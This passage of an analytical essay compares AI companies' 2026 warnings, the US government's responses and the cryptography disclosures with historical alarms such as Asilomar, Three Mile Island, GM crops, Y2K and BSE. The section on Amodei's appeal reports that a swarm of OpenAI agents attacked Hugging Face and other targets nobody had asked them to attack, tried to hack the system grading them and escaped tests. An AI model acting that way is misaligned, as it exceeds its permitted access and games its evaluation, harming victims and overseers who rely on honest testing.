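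The more favourable verdicts are also cautious. BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", but its managing director reports that the industry still disliked much of the order. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren calls the order a good start. Nguyen thinks joint testing could help both sides, because AI developers lack the national security experience to judge which risks matter and security officials lack the technical knowledge to recognise which threats are new.

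"About right" is a reasonable verdict on testing, because the evidence was uncertain and the government chose a light measure that it could tighten later. The order is weaker on repairs. Ferren points out that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, and that school districts and water treatment plants struggle to install existing repairs. The federal government had also cut its own cybersecurity workforce. The clearinghouse is supposed to help distribute repairs, but the only grants mentioned in the order are for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, and agencies would have to find the money for those in existing programmes. Paying for repairs would have been useful whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities.

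## Other AI warnings from GPT-2 to late 2026

OpenAI withheld a text generator in 2019, before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Two more warnings followed Mythos Preview in 2026. The heads of several AI companies asked for limits on their own industry that autumn, and Anthropic published an attack on new encryption standards in November. Officials responded quickly and specifically only to the encryption result, probably because outside experts could check it and had already published assessments of how serious it was.

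### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for not releasing the full model. The company was worried about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version instead, and called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

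The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from journalists, not from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The Guardian's headline that day was that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and Wired called it "too dangerous to make public". This was a natural reading of a company's refusal to publish, but it presented a precaution as a finding. By November, The Verge was attributing the claim to OpenAI without the "may", describing GPT-2 as the AI that the company "said was too dangerous to share". AbuAssar likewise writes in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that OpenAI "deemed" the model too dangerous, though the company statements quoted alongside are much milder.

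OpenAI also changed its own description. MIT Technology Review reported that the company began calling its approach a "staged release" only in May, three months after the announcement. The February version was 8% of the size of the full model. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the size in August, and the full model on 5 November.

In the meantime, selected research institutions tested the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises what OpenAI had learned by August. OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released, and knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model. No government restricted GPT-2, and OpenAI had suggested only that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects more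 systematically.

No known disaster followed the full release, and sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate. It is weaker proof than they suppose, because OpenAI never predicted a disaster. It said people might misuse the model, and its partners' results on credibility supported that. The sceptics have a stronger case when they criticise OpenAI's evidence. In February, OpenAI gave outsiders little reason to think a larger GPT-2 would do more harm than people with word processors already did. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that developers should consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it.

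Delaying the full model by nearly nine months did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. But the delay can't have achieved much once five groups had rebuilt the model. Its largest effect may have been on how people received later warnings, as research on false alarms would suggest, though nobody has measured this for AI.

### The appeal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading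 them.

Amodei admitted that the attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, but he worried about a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly. He feared that in 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack had signal value in Slovic's sense, since it mattered to Amodei mainly for what it suggested about later models.

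Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting model training.

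Outsiders could check part of this, because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings. But nobody could check Amodei's forecast about the botnet, and he attached no probability to it. Later events may not show whether he was right, either. If companies slow down and no swarm takes over the internet in 2027, his supporters can credit the slowdown and his critics can call the forecast a false alarm.

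Other AI companies reacted favourably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

President Trump responded two days later in a post quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, describing the hoax as the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everybody. He compared it to warnings about climate change. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump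 says of AI safety fears* (2026).

Amodei had written about a botnet, but Trump was replying to a claim about marching robots, which was more lurid and easier to dismiss. Kahan's work suggests that an attack like this from a party leader could split the public along party lines. The AP-NORC survey two weeks later showed little sign of such a split, as supporters of the two parties hardly differed on keeping AI under human control.

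### An accord and a new name

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

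The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and he asked Congress to write the term into law. By December, federal agencies were writing about "SI companies". If officials use the term for every chatbot, warnings about superintelligence may sound absurd, or ordinary software may sound frightening. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

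On 30 November the companies appealed again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control.

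VandeHei and Allen's column was headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Yet Amodei had written that same day that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anyone who read only the headline would have thought he wanted a much stricter policy than he did.

No binding US law had followed by 2 December, when VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since the first essay. California and New York had passed their frontier AI laws before the autumn warnings.

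Whether this was an underreaction depends on which proposal the government should have adopted. Suppose the botnet disaster would cost $300 billion, which is within Amodei's range, and consider two policies with invented figures. Mandatory evaluators that cost $0.5 billion and prevent 10% of the loss are worth having if the probability of the disaster is above about 1.7%. A compulsory slowdown that costs $60 billion in delayed benefits and prevents 40% of the loss is worth having only if the probability is above 50%. Someone could therefore find Amodei's evidence strong enough to justify the evaluators but far too weak to justify the slowdown.

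The charge that the government underreacted seems fair on outside evaluation. Officials knew that agents had escaped from tests, and the main developers had already accepted outside evaluation in principle, so a legal requirement would probably have been a small burden. There was also a new reason to doubt that developers would police themselves. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The evidence doesn't establish that the government should also have imposed a speed limit.

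### An attack on future encryption

On the day of the renewed appeals, Anthropic published a result about lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids. Two new US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on this kind of cryptography. The standards agency, NIST, adopted them because future quantum computers should be able to break much of the encryption in use today.

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. The company called these substantial advances but said in its summary that they did not currently affect any production systems.

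This time, days of speculation about a "bombshell" preceded the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems behind both standards faster than earlier methods, but only for very large keys. It said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards use.

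A new panel of 21 experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) at the same time. Anthropic had shown the work to several members two weeks earlier. The members used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. The panel judged that breaking the standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest keys in the standards.

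An attack can be an important discovery and still be useless today, because theorists care about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²), where n is the size of each block in the lattice. At the standards' block size of 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. At a block size of 16,384, the old attack takes 2^8192 steps and the new one only 2^3920. Designers who want more security under the current standards add more blocks and keep each at 256, so they don't move towards the sizes where the new attack is faster.

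Besides reassuring people, the panel said it expected the attack to improve soon and wanted NIST to standardise alternatives that rely on different mathematics. It also advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older encryption with far fewer resources.

Much of the specialist coverage was similarly measured. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, told readers that the research was not a reason to worry. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. His agreement is useful because Anthropic had chosen who saw the work in advance.

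On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its new standards. It also urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. The two messages are consistent because it is the older encryption that people need to replace.

### The discoveries that nobody would describe

By then another disclosure was causing alarm. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices revealed that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, but did not say which. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately.

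Other people tried to supply the missing details. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, recounts that the head of the internet company Cloudflare posted "do not ignore this", then backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The Wall Street Journal's headline mentioned fears of a "Bitcoin Doomsday". Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. He later added that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a method used across much of the internet. Another cryptographer inferred much the same from the NSA's list of methods to remove.

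In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) blames the panic on the lack of solid information. He warns that a rushed replacement of encryption will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. He also criticises NIST, whose expression of confidence seems to cover only the published research, not the secret discoveries.

Panic followed the vague disclosure that week but not the detailed one, although both involved the same companies and the same subject. Secrecy probably added to the alarm, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect when people have few facts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the secret discoveries seem to affect encryption that people use now and may simply be more serious. Officials also had a good reason to hold back details that would help attackers.

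The government's strictest step was to restrict research. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the companies' findings. CIRG had asked for nearly the opposite, that AI companies work with cryptographers and share their findings, including which systems resisted attack. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's step is a sensible precaution or an overreaction while the evidence is secret.

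### How the three episodes compare

| | GPT-2, 2019 | The appeal to slow down, autumn 2026 | The lattice disclosure, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was the claim? | People might misuse a text generator | AI agents could soon do catastrophic damage | A quantum attack works better than expected on very large keys |
| How was it worded? | As a concern, without a forecast | As a worry with a date but no probability | As a theoretical advance with no practical effect today |
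| Who could check it? | Research partners and groups that rebuilt the model | METR for the incident, nobody for the forecast | Any cryptographer, some with two weeks' notice |
| What did the US government do? | Nothing | Trump called the danger a hoax, then brokered a voluntary accord | NIST backed its standards and urged faster adoption |
| What followed? | A full release, no known disaster and a reputation for hype | Renewed appeals and no new law | A separate alarm about secret discoveries |

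Wording alone does not explain these differences. NIST could be specific within three days because cryptographers agree on how to measure the resources an attack requires, and the answer required no new law and threatened no major industry. Amodei was asking the government to slow down companies that Trump regards as central to his legacy. Trump might still have called Amodei's forecast a hoax even if it had included a probability and a panel's assessment.

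### What companies gain from warnings

One possible answer to Trump's question about why companies would want regulation is "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, used the term for Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen quote his reasoning that evaluators and audits are fixed costs, which large developers can absorb and the makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $10 million. Legislators could exempt small developers, as the computing thresholds in existing laws tend to do, but the rules would then miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

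Others suspect that the warnings are marketing, because calling a model dangerous enough to destroy the world implies that it is also capable enough for office work. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which adds to the suspicion. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is poor evidence of marketing, though, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

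ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes a third charge, from Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She argues that talk of unproven threats diverts attention from present ones, such as military AI systems that already kill people. The experiments on distraction found no such effect on individual opinion, but they did not test what companies choose to discuss with governments. The report also lists hacking among the uncomfortable subjects, but the charge fits hacking less well than military AI because Amodei based much of his case on a hacking incident.

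Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that all these stories are clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and other researchers gave up valuable shares when they quit. Alexander also shows that the leaders' fears predate their companies, since Amodei was debating how to handle the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry.

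This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear and that Amodei's concern is sincere. It is much weaker evidence about his forecast for the next 6–12 months, which the 2024 survey did not cover, or about the law he wants. A sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei means what he writes but asks why the head of the company winning the race should set the pace.

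### Whether a claim is true

A speaker's motive affects how strong his claim is as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. An independent institute would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Its warning is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it should raise their estimate to about 32%. A company that profits from alarm might warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. Its warning is only one and a half times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it should raise the estimate to about 7%.

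If the company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, people should ignore it and keep their estimate of the danger at 5%, not lower it to 1%. Trump and some of the cynics make roughly this mistake when they treat the companies' motives as evidence that there is no danger.

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to act on it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI also paused training for a time. A company that privately thought the danger was nonsense would be less likely to do either, though it might welcome a short delay for other reasons. The people who dismiss the warnings also have financial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Those interests don't prove them wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't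 prove Amodei wrong.

Anthropic stood to gain from the lattice result too, because it showed what an unreleased model could do. That hardly matters, since a cryptographer who distrusts the company can check the algorithm herself. Nobody can check a forecast about 2027 that way, so people argue about whether to trust Amodei.

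## Historical cases of alarm

Nobody can yet say whether Amodei's forecast about AI agents was right, but people have had decades to judge some older alarms. Biologists warned about gene splicing in 1974, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, Europe turned against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. None of these led to the disaster people feared, which could mean that the alarm was excessive, the precautions worked, or people were lucky.

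### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could give people cancer, and in June 1971 another biologist phoned Berg to object. Berg postponed that part of the work.

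In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Scientists complied, and the following February about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the organisers wanted speakers to concentrate on hazards and play down benefits. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

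The scientists at Asilomar voted overwhelmingly to resume recombinant DNA research with safeguards. The final statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore lab coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and used bacteria that could not survive outside. The statement also deferred a few experiments. The rules were deliberately stricter at first, and scientists were to revise them as evidence came in. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, adopted them on an interim basis the day after the vote.

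The alarm then spread to local and national politicians. Time's *Doomsday* quotes the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts: "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Harvard and MIT suspended some of their research at the city council's request while eight citizens reviewed it. The council then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the national ones. In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a federal commission like those for atomic energy. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the bill died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other.

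The NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research substantially at the end of 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s. By 1995 scientists had done millions of such experiments with no documented hazard to public health, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Much of this history comes from people with reputations at stake, though the safety record does not depend on their word. Berg and Singer had helped to organise Asilomar, and Fredrickson had run the NIH during the dispute.

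The strictest laboratory rules turned out to be unnecessary, but they were a reasonable response to the evidence of 1975, when experts disagreed about the danger and had almost no data. A permanent ban would have blocked the experiments they most feared, which were also the ones that could have shown whether the fear was justified. The pause and the rules probably set research back by two or three years at most.

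A more serious criticism is that the meeting considered only laboratory safety. A group called Science for the People told the participants in an open letter that such decisions needed public involvement, but they never formally discussed it. They also left out the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses were still speculative.

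That answer is fair for human genetics but doesn't justify leaving out biological weapons, which the conference also did. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A debate in California would hardly have stopped that programme. But scientists had presented the danger as an accident in a well-meaning laboratory, and the resulting rules did not address deliberate harm.

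*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines how closely the conference resembled preparations for AI safety. One difference is that the biologists who asked for a pause in research were giving up their own experiments, and few of them then had companies or investors to satisfy.

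### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor's core melted, but the building around it held in most of the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear increase in cancer, though one reanalysis did. A presidential commission concluded that the main effect on health was mental distress.

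Officials caused some of that distress. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor announced that everything was under control, then said hours later that the situation was more complex than the company had told him. On the third day a helicopter measured high radiation directly above the plant. NRC staff in Washington mistook this for a reading beyond the site and recommended an evacuation. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left. Over the weekend NRC officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, then decided it couldn't because there was no oxygen to burn it.

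Journalists reported the Three Mile Island accident to an audience that could already picture a meltdown, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. But the official messages were also inconsistent, and calmer reporting could not have fixed that.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. The small number of injuries does not make these measures an overreaction, because the accident had exposed a real weakness. A 1975 government study had put the chance of such an accident at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With about 70 American reactors, that is between one accident every three and a half years and one every 350 years. The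 study had left out human error, which made the accident much worse.

Hansen and Tickner show in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that utilities in the United States were already cutting back on new reactors before the accident. The dates therefore do not support critics' further claim that the accident ended the construction of new reactors there. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by at least a year. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 more. The energy crisis had raised their fuel bills, inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

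The accident may have prolonged the slump, but it did not start it. Hansen and Tickner emphasise economics and cite an estimate that the cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s. But some of that increase came from redesigning half-built reactors to meet the new rules, so the economic explanation partly includes the reaction to the accident.

The possible overreaction is therefore smaller than one would infer from the number of reactors never completed, though it could still be large. Where utilities burned coal instead, caution led to deaths from air pollution. Nobody can say how many, because that depends on how many reactors utilities would have finished if the valve had closed.

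### Modified crops in Europe

In 1996 two British supermarkets began selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. The tins had clear labels, cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and sold well. That autumn American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. Months earlier, after years of reassuring the public, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people.

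In 1998 a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his work flawed, but newspapers were already writing about "Frankenstein foods". Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients. By the end of 1999 the purée made from modified tomatoes was also off the shelves. Its label had not become more alarming, but shoppers no longer trusted the people who vouched for the contents. The calming effect of labels that researchers found in Vermont may therefore depend on when a label appears and who vouches for the product.

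The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing the crops. The moratorium ended in 2004, once those rules were in force. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but did not decide whether the crops were safe. In the mid-2020s European farmers could still plant only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and many countries banned it.

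The fear appears to have been unfounded. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. Berg and Singer had complained two decades earlier that precise genetic changes faced stricter rules than conventional breeding, which can introduce unknown changes. European caution also affected other countries. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

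Others see legitimate precaution, because food safety was only one of the issues. British field trials reported in 2003 found that growing genetically modified beet and oilseed rape with their accompanying weedkillers left fewer weeds and insects than growing conventional crops. In focus groups in five countries, Claire Marris and her colleagues found that people were less worried about dying from the food than about who benefited, who would be responsible if something went wrong, and why nobody had asked them.

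The break-even test helps explain why shoppers were so hard to persuade. The first genetically modified crops mostly helped farmers, so European shoppers gave up very little by avoiding them, and even a tiny risk could justify doing so.

A temporary European moratorium on new genetically modified crops was defensible on the evidence available in 1999. But the food-safety case for it grew weaker every year, and the restrictions eased far less than the evidence warranted. The scientists at Asilomar had written their rules expecting them to change, whereas European governments faced voters and supermarkets that wanted the restrictions kept.

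### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, a bank's program might subtract 99 from 00 and calculate that a loan made in 1999 was minus 99 years old. Engineers could check for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and many programs failed the test.

The faults' wider effects were much less certain, with predictions ranging from a few wrong bills to power cuts and a global recession. The consultant Peter de Jager had warned of the problem in a 1993 article headlined "Doomsday 2000", and many firms that repeated the warning also sold repairs. American regulators required listed companies to disclose their preparations, and Congress limited companies' liability for sharing information about faults. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States.

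Very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Italy and Russia started preparing for the Y2K bug late and spent far less, yet they also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending elsewhere had therefore been unnecessary. The comparison is weaker if the countries that spent more also had more vulnerable systems. Suppose one country has 10,000 vulnerable systems and another has 500, and that 5% of the systems in each would fail without repairs. If the first country repairs 95% of its 500 faults and the second repairs none of its 25, both will have 25 failures, even though the first country's repairs prevented 475.

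Countries that spent little also benefited from other people's work. Software companies sold the same corrected programs everywhere, and late starters could learn from early ones which equipment didn't need checking. Spending little would have worked less well if every country had waited.

Comparing similar organisations in one country avoids some of these problems. Many small American firms and schools did almost nothing and had little trouble, which suggests that it was sensible for them to wait and fix whatever broke. That approach would have been reckless for a bank with millions of accounts. The alarm probably led to spending on both necessary repairs to large systems and excessive checks on minor ones, so it is not very useful to judge the spending as a whole.

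### Counting false alarms

Four famous cases can't show how often governments overreact. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count overreactions in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They searched publications and interviewed experts for cases that someone had called needless regulation, and found 88.

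They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95%), that the risk did not exist. To decide, they looked first at reviews by international panels, then at national ones and then at journal articles. Their list breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
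| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Cancer warnings on saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They count four false alarms in 88 cases, which is less than 5%, but 43 of those cases were undecided or never regulated. Without them, the rate is four out of 45, or about 9%. If half of the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20. None of these figures measures the error rate of precautionary rules in general, because the 88 cases were ones that critics had chosen to complain about.

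Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original study's criteria could label a risk "real" without evidence of harm. For example, the criteria treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary rules, complains in a comment published by Cambridge Network that the review counts an alarm only if regulators acted on it. The group wrongly says that the review lists the MMR vaccine as undecided, but the vaccine is a good example of its point. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so there was no mistaken regulation to count, yet many frightened British parents refused it for their children.

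The count also doesn't measure overreaction, because a rule against a real danger can still be far too expensive, and acting on a false alarm may have been a sound decision at the time. The best example of such a decision is the response to an earlier swine flu, in 1976. Twelve American soldiers fell ill and one died from a strain resembling the 1918 influenza, which had killed tens of millions. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. Health officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

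Hansen and Tickner count the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign as a false alarm but doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists believed then. Still, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Officials feared that distribution would take too long, but the full committee never properly discussed the idea. The comparison with the 1918 pandemic may have made it hard to consider a slower response.

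### A cycle of panics

Some people think that alarm about AI is just the latest in a long series of technology panics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how these panics recur. In 1941 a paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar fears followed about comics, television, video games and social media.

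Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People first become worried about a new technology, often blaming it for a problem society already has. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, then ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the same crude questions, such as whether the technology harms children. Before they can produce useful answers, a newer technology appears and everyone moves on to it.

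Orben describes a failure of research as much as an excess of fear. In her account, people stopped asking about the earlier worries before evidence had settled them, so the absence of fear about radio today doesn't prove that every such fear was groundless. Her cases are mostly about media and young people, where any harm is gradual and hard to measure. A model that can write exploits poses a more specific danger, and engineers can test for part of it.

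In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro used the idea of a panic cycle to argue that policymakers should pause new AI rules until the hysteria passed. Orben's work only partly supports their argument. She thinks strict precaution could block useful technologies, but warns that by the time the evidence is clear, a technology may be too entrenched to control. On her account, a government that waits for the panic to pass will probably find that the public has moved on without learning whether the danger was real.

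A poor record of past warnings also does not settle how to respond to the next one. Even if 95% of technology panics had been groundless, a 5% chance of disaster would still justify the licensing rule in the earlier example. But the count includes panics over things like comic books, which were never likely to cause a $500 billion disaster, so anyone applying the 5% figure to AI would have to show that AI resembles the technologies counted.

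## Historical cases of complacency

Officials have sometimes played down real dangers. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs, a century before the government banned the mineral. British ministers assured people for years that beef was safe, then had to announce that it had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. The day after the space shuttle Columbia launched, NASA engineers saw that foam had hit it, and the shuttle broke up two weeks later. In all three cases someone had reported the danger, but the way people described it helped weaken the response.

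### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, apparently without harm to people who ate them, and scientists expected BSE to behave the same way. An expert group under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

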